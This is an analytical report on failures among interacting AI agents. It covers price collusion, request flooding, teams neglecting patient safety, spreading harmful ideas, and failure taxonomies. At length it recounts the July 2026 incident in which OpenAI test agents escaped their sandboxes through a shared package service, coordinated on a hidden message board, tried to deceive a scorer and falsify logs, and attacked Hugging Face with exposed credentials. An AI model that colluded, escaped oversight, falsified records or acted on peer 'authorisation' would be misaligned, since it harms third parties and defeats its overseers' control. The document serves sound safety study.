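Suppose three suppliers each pay $10 for a pair of gloves, and buyers always choose the cheapest seller. If all three charge $16, they share a profit of $6 per pair, or $2 each on average. A supplier that cuts its price to $15.99 earns $5.99 on the next pair, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing after that. Keeping the price at $16 earns it more, on average, after three sales. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high this way without an agreement.

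Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game in which all had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

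A company could catch the first kind of collusion by reading the agents' messages, but not the second, which involves no messages. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition also pushes sellers towards the same price. Collusion would keep that price well above cost, but Anthropic gives no price levels for the games without a private channel.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, three seller agents had a cost of 10 and could message one another over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or if items kept selling at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. The persona may encourage collusion, but a gap between none and three would occur by chance about one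 time in six. The researchers also found that warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when exploitation was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it.

In another of their simulations, agents A, B and C queued for a graphics processor. Each had a ten-hour job in two stages, and only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A promoted C in four of six trials and never promoted B. When promotions were free, A and C tended to use all the cheap hours, and B never finished. When each promotion cost $80, the alliance between A and C was only temporary.

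Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure, but the original queue would have left all three jobs unfinished. Each agent would have completed its first stage, leaving two cheap hours, and none could have afforded the second stage at the higher price. The alliance was unfair to B, but it completed two jobs. Whether the alliance was a coordination failure depends on whether the principals care more about equal access or finished work.

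### Overcrowded and unused resources

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that tried 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

An agent that asks more often probably has a better chance at the next free slot, whatever the others do. When all the agents ask constantly, none has an advantage and the requests flood the system. The figures show that an enormous number of requests were wasted, but not how much work was lost, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, and notes that this would depend on the agents' prompts and their willingness to collaborate. A limit on requests per agent, enforced by the queue,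 would not depend on either.

Agents can also crowd a resource against their own interests. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had populations of 50 GPT agents choose a road. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents seem to have made the same prediction about one another, which became wrong because they all acted on it.

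Two other model families shifted in the same direction without settling on one road. When people joined the groups, they increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

Agents that make similar choices can also leave capacity unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when every agent had a different number, 5.12 when all nine had the same number, and 6.00 when they had no number. Gemini groups also did best with different numbers, while Haiku agents all chose option A in every condition.

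The researchers used the same 216 prompts for the shared and the different numbers and changed only which agents worked together. Sol agents chose A 160 times with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones, so individual behaviour was almost the same overall. But different numbers spread the choices more evenly across groups, so running the prompts one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

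### Problems that no agent takes on

People in a group may ignore a problem because each expects someone else to deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and researchers have found something similar in teams of agents that share a goal.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks, each of which set a business goal against an ethical one. Organisations running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated a sample of proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

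Part of the problem was how the organisations divided the work. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped including those agents. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

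In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the two software tasks further. One was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient on average.

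The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a manager and eight programmers, all on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small on another.

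Better models don't reliably remove the gap. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 almost eliminated it on the sepsis and consulting tasks but left it unchanged on the recommender. In the later experiment, the gap on sepsis was large again with the newer Opus 4.6. The teams had different structures in the two papers, so the comparison isn't exact.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues required the manager, other programmers or dedicated reviewers to approve each piece of work. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither kind of review consistently closed the gap, and neither did making every programmer personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

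The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams using every model back to the single-agent level. It also nearly closed the gap on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

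To find out why, the researchers had a language model check whether any agent in a run tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points on sepsis, but by only 4 points after the analysis controlled for these behaviours, which therefore statistically explain 84% of the gap. They explain only 6% of the safety document's benefit, which probably came from making the agents' decisions more cautious.

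The 84% figure is less secure because the model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's final result. This may have biased it toward finding neglect in bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the GPT models they tried. The success of the safety lead is stronger evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because the researchers changed who was responsible and the results improved.

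### A separate agent for each user

Coordination becomes harder when agents serve different people and have no common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had their own agent. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four settings where users competed for a shared resource. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

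| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team whose agents could talk | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | An extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents the release manager's priorities |
| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled successfully | 70.5% | Firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
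| Group order or booking | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

With the shared computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank their peers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so a company that looked only at total output would prefer them, even though some users lost their work.

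More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams handled 81% of cases successfully when their agents couldn't send messages, compared with 69.5% when they could. Agents that couldn't send messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar. Missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5 either. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the urgent facts by the end. Firmer instructions raised the team's success rate to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's.

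The special request was sent in time in at least 94% of completed group orders, but the agent placing the order had it in context in only 47–67%. This failure came largely from the design of the software, which could let an agent check out before it saw a message that had already arrived. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46% succeeded with no changes, 47% with a lead agent in charge of checkout, and 73% when the agent had to read its messages before checking out.

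Besides not having to negotiate, the coordinator had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly. That makes it a useful benchmark, but people from different companies may not want to give all their information to one agent. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that agents may not have a lead when they meet in a shared workspace that nobody set up as a team.

### Ideas that spread between agents

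Agents can also pass on beliefs and goals. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that persuade an agent to spread them. They used a language model to refine these ideas over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. In one experiment, an agent with one of these ideas joined five others on a coding project. Some ideas were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people.

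A second experiment tested longer chains of transmission. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to their files. If an agent carrying an idea passes it on in a fraction p of its meetings, it has to meet more than 1/p agents for the number of carriers to grow. Carriers that had saved a message in the file loaded into their basic instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Those that had saved it elsewhere passed it on only 17% of the time and would need about six.

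Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and agents without a task or defined identity were more susceptible. Susceptibility also varied by model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents in the coding project but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. However, GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action.

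A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely, and warned agents often persuaded a carrier to remove the idea from its files. The same method of refining ideas failed to produce one that spread through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

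Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether agents can pass on a preference without mentioning it. They told the first of six agents in a chain to favour a three-digit number associated with a particular animal in that agent's model. The agents discussed the number, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. The preference for the animal still spread along the chain, though it weakened at each step. For three of the ten animals, the sixth agent's preference was significantly stronger than after conversations about random numbers.

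Anderson thinks open persuasion is easy to counter at present, but this hidden influence is much harder to filter or monitor. A filter that searches for the animal would find nothing, and a warning about persuasive ideas may not help an agent that sees only a conversation about numbers. But the number is visible, so a monitor could flag agents that keep praising a number for no reason. The association also depends on the model, so a chain of different models should interrupt the influence.

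The hidden influence has also had only small effects on anything related to safety. In a chain of three agents, the choice of number changed accuracy on a test of truthfulness by at most 1.8 percentage points. Weckbecker and colleagues used small models that are now old, so the result shows that such influence is possible but is weak evidence about current systems.

Timing may affect how well a defence works. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a belief was harder to remove from a population than to keep out. A company should therefore warn its agents before they interact with other agents. But reminders don't work against every kind of spread. In competitive games, agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that repeating their original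 instructions often made this worse. It worked better to reinforce traits the model had already shown.

### Whether "emergent" means more than "unexplained"

A sceptic could argue that people call a failure "emergent" only because they haven't found its cause yet. Sellers match prices because it is profitable, and agents flood a queue because asking more often seems to help. On this view, researchers who know the agents' incentives and dispositions can fully explain the group's behaviour.

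Few of the failures that appear only when agents interact would count as emergent under a strong definition. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as something that people cannot deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. Economists could explain tacit collusion, for example, long before language models existed.

But testing agents one at a time can miss a failure that is easy to explain afterwards. The result of the experiment with shared and different numbers has a simple explanation, yet the individual prompts were the same in both conditions. Similarly, testing one Mythos Preview agent on the sepsis task would not have warned a hospital how many more cases a team's program would miss.

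A sceptic could argue that better tests of single agents would help. A developer could place one seller among scripted competitors that always match its price, and check whether the seller keeps its price high. Such tests take few resources and are worth running, but the developer has to guess how the competitors will behave, and real agents also respond to the seller. Anderson accepts that a test of one agent might bring out the same harmful behaviour, but argues that it can't show how a larger group would develop. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations when agents share resources.

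Whether a failure counts as emergent therefore depends partly on how good the individual tests are. Calling a failure emergent is also no reason to stop looking for its cause, since a simple software change may prevent many of the failures, as it did with the group orders.

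## One incident with all four causes: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found one another through a service they all used. Investigators have published much of what the agents wrote and reasoned, so the incident is a good test of whether the four sources of failure can be told apart in practice.

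The two main accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside review. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

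### How the agents found each other

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

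Every sandbox could fetch software from the same internal package service. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could use the service to leave messages for other agents, and asked for ideas. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without completing it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would examine the records of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They started looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including falsifying those records.

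Some agents hoped that material stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to break into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part, running commands on dozens of servers and copying private data.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's scorer evaluated only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

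### Design: isolation that relied on a shared service

The agents had separate computers but could all write to the same package service. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service was not built to isolate its users from one another. Agents could see traces of one another's downloads before any of them left a message, and the minimal permissions they needed to install software also let them post messages.

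The agents also used the package service to reach the internet. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which had its own internet access.

Under the working rule, this counts as a design fault only if OpenAI had good reason to foresee the problem. Perhaps it didn't in early May, since few engineers would expect a package store to become a message board. But agents in training left their first message there on May 12, and an internal team saw such activity later that month. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using the service as a message board and a route into the network. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. By the time OpenAI restarted its evaluations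 on July 7, the company as a whole had ample warning, although the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board.

### Training: a habit of contacting other agents

OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In its investigation, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised other channels during training. It believes the habit generalised from multi-agent training, where working with other agents helps agents succeed.

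In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and training sometimes rewarded this. One agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

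A fault caused by training should also appear when the model is used in other systems, and this one did. The May messages came from agents looking for a missing data file, a task unrelated to ExploitGym. The behaviour also persisted even though, according to Wijk and colleagues, the ExploitGym prompt made it clear that agents should use only the specified weakness. Forlini points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it ruled out the agents' other actions.

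It is less certain that multi-agent training produced the habit, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model that had skipped this training. The design may also explain it. According to software developer Simon Willison's timeline of OpenAI's conference talk, training of the persistent model began on June 11, and the model had access to the package service and the messages earlier models had left there. The model may have learned to use message boards partly because it found one during training. If so, the design fault helped cause the training fault, which then made the design fault more dangerous.

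GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the break-ins and copied some private data, which suggests that the research model's unusual persistence was not essential for taking part in the attack. Sol agents made up 5% of the attackers, but the published figures don't include how many Sol agents OpenAI launched, so this share doesn't show whether Sol was less likely to attack.

### Configuration: fewer safeguards and unsolved tasks

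OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also gave the agents a simpler system prompt than its products use. The monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running on these evaluations.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym compromised infrastructure it was not supposed to touch. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with an OpenAI product's harness and system prompt. This is strong evidence for a configuration fault, because OpenAI already had the safer set-up but chose a different one for the evaluation.

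The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and it names the product as ChatGPT in one place and as the coding tool Codex in another. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the figure can't show which change had more effect. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agents in this test had a message board to find.

The choice of tasks mattered too. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

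ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. Whether a model has solved a task doesn't show whether it is one of these. If the estimate is right, models had already passed some of these tasks by other means, and a scorer that checked only the flag would not have detected it.

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the message board. Some had far larger budgets than those in OpenAI's products, so they had days to look for a way around a task they couldn't do.

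### Interaction: permission from agents with no authority

One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its user had asked it to attack the test program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's computers. Another agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

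Agents also took on goals that did not help with their own tasks. One coordinator made about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to help the others learn more about the scorer. When one of them hesitated, a peer urged it to honour its commitment because the result could "save hundreds".

Several agents contributed to the break-in. The one that started the message board asked for Hugging Face credentials, a second found them, and a third ran the first commands on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with very long runs.

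On July 11, after an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most of them probably had motives beyond following orders. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. The AI classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. The reviewers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

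Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But such objections rarely changed what agents did. The reviewers' search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

An interaction fault must be absent before the run and from every agent tested alone, so the evidence only partly fits the definition. The agents' willingness to defer to one another came at least partly from training. Their willingness to misuse credentials did not depend on this message board, since on May 13 a training agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file after its own searches had failed.

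The messages did arise during the run. The "GO" created a permission that nobody had given. Agents reasonably inferred from the research paper that the scorer was strict, but they passed this on as established fact, and hundreds of them worked on defeating a check that OpenAI had never installed. This resembles the purchasing agents' false confirmation of a supplier's bank details, except that the agents here also ran experiments on the scorer, and those experiments failed to correct the mistake.

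### What a single fix would have changed

The design fault is the cause most likely to have been necessary, since the agents' known route to Hugging Face ran through the package service. Without the fault, they would have needed another way out, and there is no evidence that they had one in July. Removing the service's internet access would probably have prevented this attack, but it would not have stopped the agents from cheating or from attacking OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19.

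OpenAI had already tried a narrower repair. On July 5 and 6, it rebuilt the package service, which erased the original message board. It also withdrew a shared credential and blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator rights. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents started a new board the next day. They therefore didn't need the old messages or the shared credential to start it, though the model's exposure to the first board may have helped.

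Using the production harness and prompt might also have prevented the attack, but the hundredfold figure isn't enough to tell. If every agent had decided independently, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700. But the agents did not decide independently, so the seven might never have found one another, or one of them might have found a way into Hugging Face and posted it for all the other agents.

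Better monitoring would have given OpenAI a chance to intervene. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff did not stop the evaluation after the June 27 alert.

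The four categories fit this human failure poorly. They were made to locate faults in the agents' system, not to explain why people let a known problem continue, so an investigator who used only these categories could easily leave it out. The failure could count as a design fault if the system is taken to include OpenAI's staff and procedures.

Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have kept most of the agents off the board. Telling the agents how the scorer worked would have removed the main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they could then have submitted flags they hadn't earned, and OpenAI would have recorded the cheating as hacking skill.

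Nobody yet knows how much the agents' influence on one another added to what each would have done alone. Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those on the board were not a typical sample. A good test would give the same model the same tasks and settings, and let only a randomly chosen half of the agents read one another's messages. Outsiders can't run this test on the research model because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

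An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that separate agents can coordinate even without OpenAI's models or a leaky sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, which later agents did. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

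### Where the two reports differ

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Their review covers June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they examined is from July 7 or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the later attack on OpenAI's network or the model's training, so the explanation based on multi-agent training relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, though the reviewers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

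The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught these agents making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. They noticed no deliberate deception by their own agents but could not rule it out.

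The two reports differ about the agents' motive, though mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to understand the scorer. But OpenAI's shorter account also says that reasoning about the scorer kept agents going after they had the flags, and the reviewers found that 89 of the 100 agents they classified were interested in solutions or other agents' records. The reviewers also warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

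The reports are harder to reconcile on the falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the recorded results of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be right only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers. This matters to investigators because a record that agents can alter is poor evidence of what they did.

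### How OpenAI is changing its training

OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long jobs, even when they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive peers. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and monitoring the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

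Distrust of unauthorised instructions is a better target than general suspicion, but OpenAI has not yet published results for this training.

Its plan also doesn't mention teaching agents to report other agents' misconduct. That would have helped in July, when most of the agents that refused withdrew without reporting the others. Training alone might not be enough, because one agent that recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face considered notifying someone but concluded there was "no user" to tell. The harness would also have to give agents a way to reach a person.

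## How failure taxonomies classify what goes wrong

A failure taxonomy sorts kinds of failure into categories by a stated rule. Taxonomies with different rules often give the same event different labels. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was unwanted cooperation when classified by what the agents were trying to do, a security failure when classified by the kind of harm, and a failure of a single company's system when classified by who controlled the agents. These labels are compatible because they describe different aspects of the attack. Many disputes over taxonomies likewise arise because people are sorting failures by different rules.

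### Sorting by the agents' objectives

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) in effect classifies failures by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and whether the agents had the same goal. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the planner and the payer both reorder a delayed delivery. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the fight over the Python program. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as price-fixing between sellers.

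Knowing whether agents share a goal helps in choosing a remedy. Clearer messages or shared conventions may be enough if they do, but agents with opposed goals can exchange every relevant fact and still be in conflict.

The scheme works less well when the agents' goals have little to do with the failure. In the glove order with the misread pack size, every agent's goal was to get the right number of gloves, and the fault was in a page-reading tool. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerabilities rather than their objectives.

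They also list seven risk factors, any of which can lead to more than one kind of failure:

- **Information asymmetries:** agents know different things.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the group's behaviour.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or people's choice of which agents to use, favours harmful behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
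- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make credible promises, so they miss agreements that would benefit them all.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new openings for attackers.

Hammond and colleagues say that these factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete.

### Sorting by who governs the agents

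In the Gradient Institute's 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The first tier is singular governance, in which one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, for example in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet without any central authority.

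The tier shows who can apply a remedy. The purchasing company can make its own agents report prices on a fixed form, but it can't impose that form on a supplier's agent. The tier can also change without any decision by the company. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer the researcher's emails, the four purchasing agents are no longer a closed system. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may overlook this change.

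A tier doesn't show what went wrong. An earlier Gradient Institute report addressed that question for agents inside a single organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, listed six failure modes:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's mistake passes unchecked to the next.
- **Inter-agent communication failures:** agents misunderstand, lose or ignore information.
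- **Monoculture collapse:** agents on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce a mistake by agreeing with it.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent misjudges what another agent knows or will do.
- **Mixed motive dynamics:** agents that pursue their own targets produce a bad joint result.

In their example of mixed motives, a retailer has two agents. One has to keep products in stock, and the other to minimise the money tied up in stock. The second agent starts delaying orders and then requires the finance chief to approve any order above $10,000. The first responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and has too much of some products and too little of others.

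The six modes mix causes with events. Using one model for every agent is a condition that exists before anything goes wrong, while a mistake passing down a chain happens during a run. A single incident can easily fit both.

In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues treat shared models and conformity bias as separate risk factors, both of which can lead to a failure mode called false consensus. Separating them is an improvement because they need different remedies. Using different models reduces shared mistakes, and having agents answer before they see one another's answers reduces conformity.

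Some categories still overlap. The 2026 report describes "shared-understanding drift" as a gradual loss of contact with the facts that doesn't start from any one mistake, but its main example began when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days. Reid and colleagues explain that a cascade set off the drift, so an annotator could reasonably choose either label.

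### Sorting by the kind of harm

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi et al.) in April 2025. The taxonomy classifies 27 kinds of failure in two ways. It separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which usually harm users or society. It also separates failures that are unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

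| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to agents | 4 kinds, including unfair allocation between users and loss of an organisation's knowledge | 6 kinds, including impersonating an agent and manipulating the flow of work between agents |
| Already known | 7 kinds, including invented facts and misinterpreted instructions | 10 kinds, including wrong permissions, poisoned memory and loss of data provenance (the record of where data came from) |

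Microsoft based the list on its own tests, reviews by other teams in the company, and interviews with outside developers. The split between safety and security can help a company decide which specialists should handle a failure. The other axis is less useful for fixing failures, since it only shows whether people had seen the problem before agents existed.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of testing and reported that the tests had confirmed some earlier predictions and disproved others. One new category is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions and an orchestrator accepts the claim without checking.

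Two of the other additions, supply chain compromise and plugin abuse, overlap because both cover harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description. This matters little when a company uses the list to plan tests, one of its intended uses, because a tester would only look for the same problem twice. But the overlap would make counts of each kind of failure unreliable.

### Sorting by symptom or by component

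Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built their taxonomy from 3,211 agent debates that ended with a wrong answer. They chose six broad categories in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from mistakes, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models then proposed most of the narrower labels from the debate records, and each debate could receive several.

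Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from something. The label also does little to distinguish one failed debate from another, since it applies to nearly all of them.

Of the 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in what Pitre and colleagues call persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a mistaken view of the question even after a correction. It occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the model that labelled the failed debates was given their outcomes and the model that labelled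 the successful ones was not.

Shah and colleagues grouped 385 software faults by component. They also made separate lists of 34 fault types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes, and measured which ones occurred together. Of 28 failures to install a required software library, 26 had the same root cause, a change in outside software that the agent system depended on. Of 24 cases in which agents behaved strangely, for example by repeating steps or failing to coordinate, only 12 shared the most common root cause, difficulty keeping track of an agent's state. The symptom therefore indicated the root cause much more reliably for installation failures than for strange agent behaviour.

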